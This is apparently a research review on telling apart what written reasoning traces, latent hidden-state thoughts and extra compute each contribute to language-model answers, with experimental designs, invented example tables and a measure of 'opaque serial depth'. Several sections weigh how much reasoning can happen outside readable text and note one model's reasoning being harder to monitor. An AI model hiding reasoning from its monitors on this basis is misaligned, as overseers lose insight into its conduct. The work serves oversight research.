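Ouali and colleagues took a model's thought from one question and put it into another. In one pair, Ann is 9, her brother is twice her age, and the question asks how old he will be in three years, which is 21. In the twin question Ann is 8, so the answer is 19. They gave the model the original question with the thought it had produced for the twin, and checked whether it answered 19. The last column of the table counts only pairs in which the model normally gets both questions right.

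| Method | Follows the twin's thought, all pairs | Follows it, pairs normally answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Written trace | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| CODI | 31.8% | 68.4% |
| PCCoT | 27.7% | 62.3% |
| Coconut | 7.3% | 19.2% |
| FLaRe, first training stage | 39.7% | 91.4% |
| FLaRe, second training stage | 37.3% | 76.1% |

The last column gives the fairer comparison because the written-trace model received correct reference steps, while the others received their own thoughts, which were often wrong. Even in that column, Coconut followed the transplanted thought less than a fifth of the time, which fits its flat accuracy in the budget sweep. FLaRe's second stage, which trained it on its own successful attempts, made it more accurate, but it then followed the transplanted thought less often, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean greater reliance on latent reasoning.

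### Reading latent thoughts

Researchers can try to read latent thoughts with the logit lens. Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched its output for the steps of a known correct solution. They found all the steps in 71% to 93% of cases where the model answered correctly, if they also allowed numbers taken from the question, and in 24% to 36% of cases where it answered wrongly. Because the method needs the correct solution in advance, it works worst on wrong answers that came from some other line of reasoning, which is where a reader most needs it.

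As with probes, values that are readable with the lens may have no effect on the answer. In a further test with twin questions, the twin's intermediate values were readable in Coconut's thoughts in 44.7% of pairs, but Coconut's answers followed the twin in only 8.9%. CODI's answers followed the twin in 40.3% of pairs, but the values were readable in only 24.8%, so the lens did not reveal part of what influenced its answers.

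### Loops combined with a written trace

A looped model can still write out its reasoning. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of their two-loop model to do so, and its score on the LiveCodeBench programming problems rose from 35.4% to 62.3%. They conclude that loops and written reasoning together produce a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains.

Checking that claim takes four scores, and the paper gives three:

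| LiveCodeBench | No written trace | Written trace |
|---|---|---|
| One loop | 27.4% | Not given |
| Two loops | 35.4% | 62.3% |

With two loops, the written trace added 26.9 points on LiveCodeBench. If it added the same amount with one loop, the one-loop model would score 54.3% with a trace, and the gains from the loop and the trace would add up. Any lower score would support the claim that the two help more together than separately. Yang and colleagues state that a written trace doesn't improve the one-loop model on these tasks, which would put its score near 27.4%, but they give no figures. A score that low would be surprising, since written traces help many ordinary models with programming problems, and it could mean that the fine-tuning suited the two-loop model better. On the other four benchmarks, the trace added only 2.7 to 6.6 points to the two-loop model, so the case for a large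 combined effect depends mostly on LiveCodeBench.

### Opaque serial depth

Loops and latent thoughts lengthen the calculation a model can do between readable tokens. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) proposed measuring that length as opaque serial depth. They treat a model's run as a circuit of simple operations on one or two numbers at a time, and mark the points that a person can interpret, such as the tokens. Opaque serial depth is the longest path from one marked point to the next, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Finding that circuit is usually infeasible, so researchers count the steps in one they can construct, which gives an upper bound.

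A small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output has a depth of 9 steps. The first layer takes 2 steps, one to multiply the input by its weights and one to apply a simple function. The second layer takes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps to multiply, add four numbers in pairs and apply the function. The output takes 1 + 2 = 3 steps to multiply and add. The same method gives a depth of at most 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's models with public weights.

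In an ordinary transformer, this depth grows with the number of layers and only slightly with the length of the text, because each new token is a readable point. If latent thoughts don't count as readable, each one adds the depth of another full pass, so six thoughts and the start of the answer form a chain of seven passes. A model that stores hidden states in a permanent memory and reads them back later has no fixed limit on this depth, because each stored state can build on earlier ones.

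The result depends heavily on what counts as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that to the judgement of whoever does the calculation. Sheffield and colleagues, at Redwood Research, set a stricter rule. Under their measure, NLS depth, an intermediate output counts as readable only if:

- the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images;
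- nobody has since added new kinds of output, such as continuous vectors or invented symbols;
- nobody has changed the model to treat its tokens as a code for some other kind of data.

NLS stands for "natural-language-rooted node-separated". A Coconut thought fails this test even if the logit lens can decode it. The test is more lenient about text, so reinforcement learning may garble a written trace without raising its NLS depth. Sheffield and colleagues accept this so that a developer can calculate the depth from a model's design before training it.

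For a standard transformer, they give this approximation:

NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the width of the hidden state, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. For a model with 60 layers and a width of 4,096 working on a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (48 + 17 + 17), or 4,920. If the model runs half of its layers four times and the other half once, L becomes 150 and the depth becomes 12,300. Sheffield and colleagues know of no model with public weights and ordinary written reasoning whose depth exceeds 17,000.

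### One model, two depths

Google's DiffusionGemma shows how much the choice of readable points matters. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block repeatedly until the text settles, instead of writing from left to right. Each revision passes the next one the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that blends the likely tokens, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns them.

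In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated two upper bounds on the model's opaque serial depth. If the blended vectors count as opaque, the bound is 608,016, which is 28.6 times that of Gemma 4 26B A4B, a comparable model that writes one token at a time. If the vectors count as readable, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times. The larger figure assumes 48 revisions, but the model normally stops after 12 to 16, which would lower the ratio to roughly 7 to 10.

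The researchers restricted each vector to a few tokens to see whether the vectors are readable. Keeping only the eight most likely tokens, or only those with a probability above 3%, didn't lower the model's scores on mathematics, science and programming tests. Most of the tokens above 3% matched or resembled words that ended up at or near that position. Many of the lower-ranked tokens in the top eight made no obvious sense, probably because the model was often nearly certain of the first.

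This is good evidence that DiffusionGemma doesn't need much hidden information between revisions on these tasks. Engels and colleagues caution that readable snapshots don't show how the model got from one to the next, since any token in the block can change at every revision. The Redwood rule also excludes blends of several tokens, so by its wording DiffusionGemma's vectors would still count as opaque, however well a person can read them.

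Neither version of the measure shows how much of the available depth a model uses. In the budget sweep, going from 6 loops to 64 made a looped model many times deeper but did not improve its accuracy. Depth also leaves out parallel computation, such as the kind that filler tokens allow, and does not show whether a trace is truthful.

Even ranking designs by these numbers requires care. Engels and colleagues' upper bound for Gemma 4 31B is 13,750, well below the 21,235 for the smaller Gemma 4 26B A4B. Sheffield and colleagues regard the high value for DeepSeek-V4-Pro as a flaw in their definition, because it comes from long chains of operations that involve very little computation.

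### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI hasn't published the architecture of GPT-6 Astra. Sheffield and colleagues mention that some press reports suggest it may be a looped transformer, but they treat this as unconfirmed.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said publicly that the depth of the computation graph in the company's present frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Outsiders can't check this claim, and OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth. If the claim is accurate, and if Pachocki's "depth" covers the whole path between readable tokens and not just one pass, it rules out a design that runs dozens of full passes along that path. It doesn't rule out looping, because a model that runs 60 layers twice is about as deep as one that runs 120 layers once.

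Astra may still be deeper than its immediate predecessors. Sheffield and colleagues think those models could have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra might be two or three times as deep. That would be a large increase for recent models, but the estimate is inferred from Pachocki's upper limit rather than measured.

Sheffield and colleagues, citing OpenAI's system card, report that Astra's written reasoning is also harder to monitor than that of the company's earlier models. They consider greater depth a possible cause but say the actual cause is unclear. A deeper model may need to write down fewer of its steps. But looping doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning, as the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka has pointed out, and the two-loop version of LoopCoder-v2 wrote traces and benefited from them. Changes in training could also make a trace less informative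 without any change in architecture.

OpenAI could clear up much of this without revealing the full design. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies with secret architectures report a model's depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, calculated the same way for both. To compare Astra with other models at equal compute, an evaluator would also need to know how many times each layer runs per token and whether that number changes between questions.

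## What does an experiment that separates all three factors look like?

Each test described so far settles one comparison but leaves another open. Filler adds positions for computation, but the model may be bad at using them. Editing a sentence also changes the hidden states that follow it, and steering hidden states often makes the model write more. Wang proposes running several of these tests on the same model and questions, so that an evaluator can use each comparison to rule out an explanation that the others allow.

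An experiment that separates all three factors must vary the content of the trace (S), the path of internal states (Z) and generic compute (B) independently. Each change needs a control that differs from it only in the feature being tested. Before the first run, the experimenters must write down which results would support each explanation and count against at least one rival.

### Six arms on the same questions

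An arm is one condition under which the model answers every question. The table lists the six arms in Wang's design, with invented examples based on the apple problem from the first section.

| Arm | In the apple problem | What nobody can conclude without it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The model answers at once | How much any change helped |
| Changed trace | The text 23 − 20 = 3, 3 + 6 = 9 comes before the answer | Whether written content plays a part |
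| Trace control | Equally long text comes before the answer but contains no working | Whether a gain came from the content or from the extra tokens |
| Changed internal state | The experimenter strengthens the states linked to the subtraction | Whether the internal path plays a part |
| Sham control | The experimenter changes the same states by the same amount in a random direction | Whether that particular change mattered or any disturbance would have done |
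| Compute alone | The model gives several direct answers and takes a vote | Whether the same compute would have helped as much without either change |

Wang doesn't insist on exactly six arms, provided that something in the experiment does each of these jobs.

The compute arm is useful even alongside the trace control, although both use extra compute without useful text. Neutral text often makes poor use of that compute, so an evaluator who has only the trace control is comparing the trace with an inefficient alternative. The compute arm uses a method known to raise scores, such as voting.

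Compute is also the hardest factor to vary on its own. Voting over written traces reintroduces their content. Voting over direct answers avoids this but adds only parallel computation. Extra loops add serial computation, but they do so by changing the internal states. The evaluator has to choose one of these methods and report what else it changes.

Accuracy alone may not separate the written-trace view (H2) from the internal-state view (H1), so the experiment also measures whether the model's answer is fixed before the decisive written step or forms only as the steps are written.

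### One set of results, two verdicts

Suppose an experiment gives the following results. The numbers are invented, and every arm except the baseline uses the same amount of compute.

| Arm | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 40% |
| Changed trace | 62% |
| Trace control | 48% |
| Changed internal state | 50% |
| Sham control | 42% |
| Compute alone | 55% |

The trace effect is 62 − 48 = 14 points, and the internal-state effect is 50 − 42 = 8 points. Compute alone added 15 points over the baseline, which is 68% of the best arm's 22-point gain.

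One possible verdict rule is to choose the change with the largest effect over its own control. That would be the written trace, by 14 points to 8. Another rule is to credit generic compute whenever compute alone recovers more than half of the best arm's gain, as it does here.

In Wang's description of the design, an effect of the trace that its control doesn't recover is evidence for H2, and generic compute (H0) becomes the stronger explanation if the compute arm recovers most of the gains. The invented results meet both conditions. They also meet the condition for H1, because the targeted change to the internal state did better than the sham.

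The two rules disagree because they make different comparisons. The 14-point gap measures how much better useful text is than useless text of the same length. Someone deciding how to spend the compute needs the trace's lead over the compute arm, which is only 7 points. Both figures are correct, so a researcher who chooses between them after seeing the results can support either explanation. Choosing the threshold after seeing the results creates the same problem, since 68% would no longer be enough if the compute explanation required recovering three-quarters of the gain.

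A stricter rule could credit a change only if it beats both its own control and the compute arm by at least 3 points, with a confidence interval that excludes zero. If the samples are large enough, the invented trace passes, with leads of 14 and 7 points. The internal-state change fails because it beats the sham by 8 points but trails the compute arm by 5. The experimenters could then report that the internal state affects the answer but doesn't explain more of the gain than the same compute would. The 3-point threshold is arbitrary, so the experimenters should choose it before anyone sees the scores.

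### Effects that overlap

The three invented effects add up to 14 + 8 + 15 = 37 points, although no arm gained more than 22. Many of the questions the model gets right by voting may be the same ones it gets right with a written trace, so they count toward both effects. None of the six arms combines two targeted changes, so the design can't measure this overlap.

To measure it, the experimenters have to cross the factors. In the simplest version, every run includes text of the same length and a change to the hidden states of the same size, and only their usefulness varies. These numbers are also invented:

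| | Text without working | Text with working |
|---|---|---|
| Sham change to the state | 49% | 63% |
| Targeted change to the state | 57% | 65% |

The interaction is the score with both useful changes, minus the two scores with one of them, plus the score with neither:

65 − 63 − 57 + 49 = −6

The text alone adds 14 points and the state alone adds 8, but together they add 16, which is 6 less than the sum of their separate effects. This negative interaction suggests that each can partly substitute for the other, while a positive one would suggest that each works better when the other is present. Repeating the four cells at a second compute budget adds the third factor and makes eight cells in total.

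He et al. provide a real example, because they also steered models told to reason step by step. The table shows some of their accuracy results, with the interaction calculated from the four scores. In the logic task, the model must put three objects in order.

| Model and task | Direct prompt | Steering only | Step-by-step prompt only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 24.5% | 73.3% | 79.3% | 84.1% | −44.0 |
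| Llama-3.3-70B, GSM8K | 46.7% | 88.8% | 96.1% | 96.5% | −41.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 34.5% | 60.0% | 61.1% | 62.5% | −24.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B, GSM8K | 8.4% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 82.8% | −60.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B, logic task | 59.6% | 65.6% | 50.0% | 80.8% | +24.8 |

If the two gains simply added, the smaller Llama model would reach 128% on GSM8K, so some of the negative interaction comes from the 100% ceiling on accuracy. Odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, have no upper limit. Steering multiplied this model's odds by about 8.5 and the step-by-step prompt by about 11.8. If both multipliers applied in full, accuracy would be about 97%. Measured accuracy with both was 84.1%, so the two gains overlap even after allowing for the ceiling.

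The last row shows that the interaction can change sign. For Gemma-3-4B, the step-by-step prompt alone lowered accuracy on the logic task by 9.6 points, but adding steering to that prompt raised accuracy by 30.8 points. He et al. describe the benefit of adding steering to a step-by-step prompt as marginal, which is true of most of their results but not this one. This result comes from a single evaluation run, so it needs repeating before anyone builds a theory on it. Yang et al. also claimed a positive interaction, between loops and written reasoning, but didn't publish the fourth score needed to calculate it.

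### When changing a state also changes the text

He and colleagues crossed steering with prompt type but didn't hold compute fixed. On GSM8K with the step-by-step prompt, the smaller Llama model wrote about as much with steering (227 tokens) as without it (234), and steering raised accuracy by 4.8 points. With the direct prompt, steering raised accuracy by 48.8 points, but it also made the model write nearly five times as much.

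The problem is worse in a reasoning model. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 36.8% with 66 tokens when answering directly, 74.8% with 651 tokens when steered, and 77.4% with 694 tokens when reasoning normally. Because the steered model wrote almost as much as the normal one, an evaluator who classified this run as "changed internal state" would actually be testing written reasoning triggered by steering. An internal-state arm should therefore limit the model to the same amount of text as its control, or force an immediate answer.

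Suppressing 25 reasoning-related features in Qwen3-4B lowered its GSM8K score from 61.1% to 12.1%, while its average output grew from 421 tokens to 479. The model therefore can't have failed for lack of tokens. The suppression might have damaged its processing in general, though, and only a sham suppression of the same strength could show how much of the 49-point loss was specific to those features.

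*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) used a version of this control. Strengthening a feature associated with expressions of surprise in conversation raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8% on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For comparison, the researchers separately strengthened a randomly chosen conversational feature and a randomly chosen feature unrelated to conversation. The first comparison tests whether other conversational features help as much, and the second tests whether strengthening any feature would help.

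They also fitted a statistical model that divides the effect into an indirect part, which runs through behaviours such as checking and backtracking, and a direct part, which doesn't. Both parts were significant. But "direct" only means that the effect didn't run through the behaviours they measured, so it may still depend on something else in the written trace.

### Separating the path through the text

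Zaman and Srivastava used a related method, causal mediation analysis, to estimate how much of a hint's influence passes through the trace. To measure the direct effect, an experimenter adds the hint to the question but keeps the trace the model wrote without it. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter leaves the hint out but supplies the trace the model wrote when it had the hint.

In a hypothetical example, a model produces the hinted answer with 20% probability when given neither the hint nor the trace influenced by it. The hint alone raises this to 30%, the influenced trace alone to 45%, and both together to 70%. The hint's direct effect is 10 points and its indirect effect through the trace is 25, but the total effect is 50. The remaining 15 points come from the interaction between the hint and the trace, and assigning them to either path would be arbitrary.

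In the real experiments, the direct effect was usually larger when the hint was in metadata, while the indirect effect was generally larger when the hint consisted of black squares. For Qwen3-32B, the trace made the answer suggested by the metadata less likely. These results make it hard to make a single claim about whether the trace drives a model's answers, even for one model and one type of question.

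As in the six arms, the supplied trace also changes the hidden states, so the indirect effect isn't limited to what the text means.

### Controls that need their own training

For models trained to reason in hidden states, a sham control during the run isn't enough, because the training itself may cause the gain. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained a control for Coconut, which feeds hidden states back into the model as latent thoughts. The control had the same training stages and number of thought positions, but those positions held fixed learned tokens, so nothing passed from the last layer back to the first.

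The table shows accuracy for models based on GPT-2, with and without their thoughts at test time. The arithmetic problems are from GSM8K, and the graph problems are from ProsQA, the set of questions about categories.

| Model | Graph problems | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Control with fixed tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
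| Coconut with its training stages partly mixed | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

On the graph problems, the control scored within 2.6 points of Coconut, so passing hidden states forward can explain very little of Coconut's high score. The staged training is a more likely explanation. On arithmetic, the difference was 9.3 points, but removing the thoughts lowered Coconut's score by 28 points. The 28-point drop measures how much the trained model relied on its thoughts, while the 9.3-point difference is closer to what the method gained over another way of training with the same positions. Reporting only the ablation would make latent reasoning look about three times as useful as the comparison with the control does.

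Removing latent thoughts can even improve a model's score. A version of Coconut trained with mixed stages still had latent thoughts, but its arithmetic score rose by 8.3 points when Aswal and colleagues removed them.

The control also shows that a real pattern in the hidden states may not be evidence for the mechanism a researcher has in mind. Earlier researchers had argued that Coconut searches several routes through a graph at once, because its early thoughts spread probability over several candidates and later ones concentrate it on the right one. The control showed the same pattern with no feedback between thoughts, which weakens that argument. On arithmetic, intermediate results could be read from the control's positions more often overall than from CODI's.

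### What Wang's programme found

Wang applied the framework to Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B, dividing tasks into four types according to what should help most. Wang expects methods based on internal states to work best on ordinary tasks, written traces to work best where a visible plan is part of the solution, and extra compute to work best where the main difficulty is searching through candidates. On mixed tasks, no method should be clearly best.

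The generated tasks come from four templates: carrying digits in arithmetic, following routes through a graph, planning moves and tracing code. Each template appears in all four types, so a difference between types can't simply be a difference between arithmetic and code. The arithmetic template, for example, can leave the carries unwritten, require a written and checked list of carries, or let the model branch over possible answers.

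Four standard benchmarks provide a second test. GSM8K-Platinum is a revised version of the GSM8K school mathematics set, and HotpotQA is modified so that retrieval depends on a written plan. MATH-500 represents search, and the programming set HumanEval+ represents mixed tasks. The "margin" in the table is the best approach's lead over the next best at the same recorded compute. The last two columns give the change in accuracy when the experimenter ablated the relevant hidden state or patched in a state from a correct attempt.

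| Tasks | Winner | Margin (points) | Ablation (points) | Patching (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, ordinary | Internal states | 2.4 | −9.4 | +7.0 |
| Generated, written plan | Written traces | 2.1 | −4.7 | +2.9 |
| Generated, search | Compute | 3.2 | Not given | Not given |
| Generated, mixed | Split | 0.5 | Not given | Not given |
| GSM8K-Platinum | Internal states | 1.9 | −8.6 | +6.3 |
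| HotpotQA | Written traces | 2.3 | −5.0 | +2.7 |
| MATH-500 | Compute | 3.4 | Not given | Not given |
| HumanEval+ | Split | 0.6 | Not given | Not given |

On every task where one factor mattered most, it was the expected factor, and this held for all three models. Written traces mattered more than the internal state on HotpotQA, but ablating the internal state still lowered the score by 5 points.

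Corrupting the state reduced accuracy more than corrupting the text on GSM8K-Platinum, but less on HotpotQA. When the experimenter corrupted the text and preserved the state, accuracy fell by an average of 2.0 points on GSM8K-Platinum and 6.3 on HotpotQA. When the state was corrupted and the text preserved, it fell by about 6.9 and 4.4 points respectively, calculated by subtraction from the published contrasts. The probe's early readings of the state didn't show this reversal. Its AUC at the end of the prompt was 0.70 on GSM8K-Platinum and 0.66 on HotpotQA, so an evaluator with only the probe would have thought the two tasks were similar.

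### How much weight the results can bear

Naming the winners in advance makes the predictions harder to dismiss, but the set-up of each task favoured its expected winner. If a model can retrieve passages on HotpotQA only through a written plan, methods that write good plans have an advantage. On MATH-500, a verifier reranked candidates, which suits the compute methods. The results show that changing what a task demands can change which approach wins. They are weaker evidence about which approach matters most in unmodified tasks.

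The programme also doesn't report the six arms. It compares the best method from each of three families, and the published tables give the winner's accuracy and margin but not the scores of the baseline, the trace control or the sham, so a reader can't repeat the calculation from the invented example with the real data. The verdict rule is also different. The family with the highest accuracy at matched cost wins, whether or not the factor it represents caused its lead.

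That matters because the families mix the factors. The compute family includes self-consistency, which normally votes over written traces, so its win on MATH-500 doesn't show that the content of the traces was unimportant. The internal-state family includes steering, which makes other models write more, and one method that uses a verifier, so that family's win on GSM8K-Platinum could partly come from better written reasoning or from checking.

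Wang's budgets are also small, at no more than 2.25 times the compute recorded for a direct answer. In tests by He and colleagues, the reasoning model distilled from R1 wrote 11 times as many tokens as in a direct answer on GSM8K and 34 times as many on GPQA-Diamond. Rankings in other studies changed as budgets grew, so we can't assume that Wang's results apply to reasoning models at their normal settings.

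Even within these limits, the budgets are hard to reconcile with other results. Wang reports that Llama-3.1-8B reached 86.4% on GSM8K-Platinum with an internal-state method that used 1.5 times the compute of a direct answer. On the original GSM8K, He and colleagues got 73.3% from the same model with steering, which took 4.9 times as many output tokens as a direct answer, and 79.3% with a step-by-step prompt, which took about 14 times as many. The benchmarks, prompts and steering methods differ, and the ledger may also include the prompt. If a 100-token prompt counted in full, the total for steering would be about 1.6 times that of a direct answer, and the total for the step-by-step trace about 2.9 times. Steering would then nearly fit the budget, but a written trace would have had to be shortened.

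The published figures come without confidence intervals. A lead of 3.4 points on 500 problems is 17 problems, and Wang calls a lead of 1.9 points a win and one of 0.6 points a split without saying where the boundary lies. The number of test problems is also unclear. With 500 problems and one run, every score must be a multiple of 0.2%, but two of the three MATH-500 scores, 64.3% and 54.1%, are not. The scores may be averages over several runs, or some of the problems may have been used for validation. Wang refers readers to the appendix for the split sizes, but the appendix doesn't list them.

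The ablation figures have a similar problem. The main table lists them as losses beyond those from matched shams, but the appendix lists the same figures as changes from ablation and adds a separate "sham gap", which is only 3.0 to 4.1 points on GSM8K-Platinum. The sham gap might compare ablation with the strongest sham, while the larger figures compare it with an ordinary one. Alternatively, the sham gap might be the only controlled figure, in which case less than half of the 8.6-point loss is specific to the chosen state.

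Wang is the sole author of this position paper. The missing ledger weights may be in the supplementary code, but the listing on the website CSPaper, dated April 17, 2026, includes neither code nor reviews. No independent group appears to have repeated the programme or published a detailed critique. Aswal and colleagues report their results more fully, with 95% confidence intervals and a paired test on the questions where two arms disagree, although they study a different kind of model.

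The six-arm design doesn't depend on these results, so an evaluator can use it without assuming which factor usually matters most.

### A version for models reached through an API

An evaluator who can only send text to a provider's server can't change or read internal states, so the fourth and fifth arms have to go. The other four can survive in a reduced form:

1. **Baseline.** The evaluator sets reasoning to its lowest level and asks for the answer alone.
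2. **Supplied trace.** The evaluator collects the model's written solution in an earlier run, removes any statement of the final answer, pastes the rest after the question and asks for an immediate answer.
3. **Supplied control.** The pasted text has the same length and style but contains no working for this question. It could be a solution to an unrelated problem or fluent padding.
4. **Compute alone.** The model answers directly several times and the evaluator takes the most common answer.

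Comparing the second and third arms is better than comparing a written trace with filler. In both arms, the model reads the pasted text in parallel as part of its prompt, so they match in serial computation as well as length. The serial work of producing the solution took place in the earlier run. If the model does better with the supplied trace, the trace's content is useful to it, but the result doesn't show that the model needed to write the trace out. The control shouldn't be a solution to the same problem with different numbers, because that could mislead the model instead of leaving it uninformed. The exception is when the evaluator wants to know whether the model follows such a text.

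The evaluator can match the compute arm to the second arm by counting tokens. Suppose a question has 100 tokens, the supplied trace 300 and the answer 5. The second arm then uses 405 tokens. One direct answer uses 105, so four use about the same number, and the evaluator could take five to make ties less likely. This matches only the total number of tokens. The evaluator should separately report the compute used to generate the original trace, because a real user would have to pay for it too.

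The evaluator can still measure when the answer becomes available by cutting the supplied trace at several points, as Liu and colleagues did, and noting whether the answer already appears in the text. The evaluator can also cross content with compute by running both the trace and its control with a single answer and with a vote, then using the four scores to estimate how the two factors interact.

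The evaluator must draw narrower conclusions than in the full design. If the supplied trace beats both its control and the vote by the margin set in advance, the evaluator can say that the trace's content helped beyond what this amount of generic compute provides. If the vote does as well as the trace, the evaluator has no reason to think the content added more than compute could. If the trace does no better than its control, that counts against H2, unless the model ignored the trace because it regarded the text as someone else's. None of these results can establish H1, which would require access to the internal states.

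If the provider shows only a summary of the model's reasoning, the evaluator could paste in a full trace from another model, but would then be testing whether this model can use reasoning it didn't produce. The evaluator also has to check the usage record for hidden reasoning. If the model does more of it in one arm than in another, the arms no longer match in compute, and the evaluator shouldn't attribute the difference in scores to the pasted text.

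## Which tasks, graders and sample sizes can tell the explanations apart?

The apple problem would be a poor test question for a six-arm experiment because a current model probably answers 9 in every arm. A question can separate the explanations only if they predict different answers to it. The evaluator also needs a grader that treats every arm alike, and enough questions to distinguish a gain of a few points from chance.

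### A task with known steps

A program can generate suitable questions. Suppose it arranges 40 points with made-up names in a random loop and draws an arrow from each point to the next. The prompt lists the 40 arrows in jumbled order and asks which point comes four arrows after Kem. The route is Kem, Pol, Tav, Mir, Rud, so the answer is Rud. The loop is new, so a model can't have memorised it. Every point has one arrow in and one arrow out, so Rud doesn't stand out from the others.

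The evaluator knows every step, so they can work out which answer each explanation predicts. Suppose they change Tav to Bex in the written route, and Sol is two arrows after Bex. A model that relies on its written steps (H2) should answer Sol. A model that relies on its internal path (H1) should still answer Rud. It should switch to Sol if the evaluator instead leaves the text alone and copies in the hidden state from a route through Bex. If only generic compute matters (H0), neither change should make Sol more likely than any other wrong point. An unrelated wrong answer would show only that the change had disrupted the model.

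The evaluator can also lengthen the chain by changing only one number in the prompt, to ask for the 2nd, 4th, 8th or 16th point after Kem. This can show whether filler stops helping before a written trace does. But the number of arrows is only an upper limit on the serial steps the task requires. A model could follow 16 arrows in four rounds by working out in parallel where every point leads after two arrows, then combining those results to cover four arrows, then eight, then 16.

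Wang turns one graph template into versions that make the written steps optional, require and check them, replace them with search, or combine checking with search. Wang describes these versions in only a few words, such as "ordered visible path", so the prompts in the table are invented.

| Version | What the prompt asks | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| Steps optional | Which point comes four arrows after Kem? | The right point, with or without a route |
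| Steps required and checked | The same question, with the whole route written out | The right point, if a program finds every written arrow in the list |
| Search | Each point now has three outgoing arrows. Which of Rud, Sol and Wex can you reach from Kem in exactly four? | The right point, after as many attempts as the budget allows |
| Mixed | Find and write out a four-arrow route from Kem to Rud that passes through Tav | A valid route that meets the condition |

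Scores from different versions aren't directly comparable. If a model names the right point 80% of the time but writes a fully valid route only 65% of the time, its score falls by 15 percentage points when the program starts checking the route, although the model is no worse at finding the point. The evaluator should therefore compare arms within a version, and record the final answer and whether the route is valid separately.

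### Longer chains that bring other difficulties

Questions about real facts are harder to control. On *CRiT-QA*, a 2026 benchmark built on counterfactual chains of facts, GPT-4o's score fell from 52.8 on questions with two linked facts to 36.5 on questions with four. But *CRiT-QA* also adds one misleading chain for every link in the real one, so longer questions have more misleading chains. This makes the benchmark harder, as intended, but the drop could come from either the longer real chain or the extra misleading ones. Testing each length with both two and four misleading chains would separate these causes.

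*R-Horizon* (2025) lengthens tasks by joining existing problems so that they depend on one another. Scores on such tasks should fall even if the links cause no difficulty, because a model that solves each problem 90% of the time will solve five in a row only about 59% of the time. The right comparison is the same five problems in one prompt without the links.

A model may also fail because it doesn't know one of the facts. *Omanic* (2026) tests each step as a separate question. Even when models knew every fact, their direct answers to the combined questions were right only about 60% of the time. At the fourth step, the error rate was 33.0% when models had to build on their own earlier answers and 28.3% when they received the correct ones. Most errors at that step therefore didn't come from earlier mistakes.

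In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani lengthened one question a step at a time. The model has to identify a city, find the inventor its airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the element whose atomic number equals that count. The table shows how often two OpenAI models answered correctly without writing out their reasoning.

| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Samples per model |
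|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, but on the longest river through Albert Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% | 20 |

With 50 samples, Astra's fall from 70% to 62% could be chance, but its fall from 62% to 20% is too large for that. These results come from one question, and another with the same number of steps might give a different pattern. Subramani had suspected that Astra did well on earlier tests because it had trained on the problems, but mostly dropped that suspicion after it answered newly invented ones. The post omits the answers to keep them out of future training data.

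### Scores with room to move

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested Astra without a written trace on 37 benchmarks. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them. On a task that requires looking up a chain of entries, it scored 100% without filler and with every length of filler from 10 to 1,000 counting tokens. That result can't show whether filler helps, because the score could not go any higher. On competition mathematics, where Astra scored 77.1% without filler, adding filler raised its score.

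A score near zero causes the same problem in reverse. Astra and Sol both scored 0% on Subramani's decoding puzzle, so the puzzle can't rank them or show whether an intervention harms either one. An evaluator can avoid both problems by running a small pilot and adjusting the length of the chain until the baseline score is near the middle of the scale. Different models may need different lengths.

### Benchmarks that leave no room to write

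Some benchmarks measure how much a model can work out before its first token. Hagendorff and Fabi (2025), in *Beyond Chains of Thought*, have the model signal its solution by its choice of language. In one item, the model must respond to an unrelated task in a language such as German if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5, and in English if 2 + 5 is greater. The language of the first token shows what the model concluded before it could write any reasoning.

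The benchmark has 4,000 items covering eight kinds of reasoning, from arithmetic to judging what another person believes. Among 18 models without reasoning training, GPT-4.5 scored highest, at 74.7%, and Llama 4 Scout scored lowest, at 11.5%. GPT-4.5 had generated most of the items, which may have given it an advantage.

English is never the right answer in the main test, so a model could score 100% by always switching languages, without solving anything. To check for shortcuts, Hagendorff and Fabi tested the models on 800 reversed items, where English was right. They consider the models' average score of 86.5% evidence against shortcuts. But English is the models' default language, so a model that ignored the question and usually answered in English would also do well on the reversed items.

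If a model ignores the question, its two scores should add up to about 100%, because any habit that raises one score lowers the other. So if GPT-4.5 scored well above 25.3% on the reversed items, it must have used the question. Mixing both kinds of item in one test would make this check automatic.

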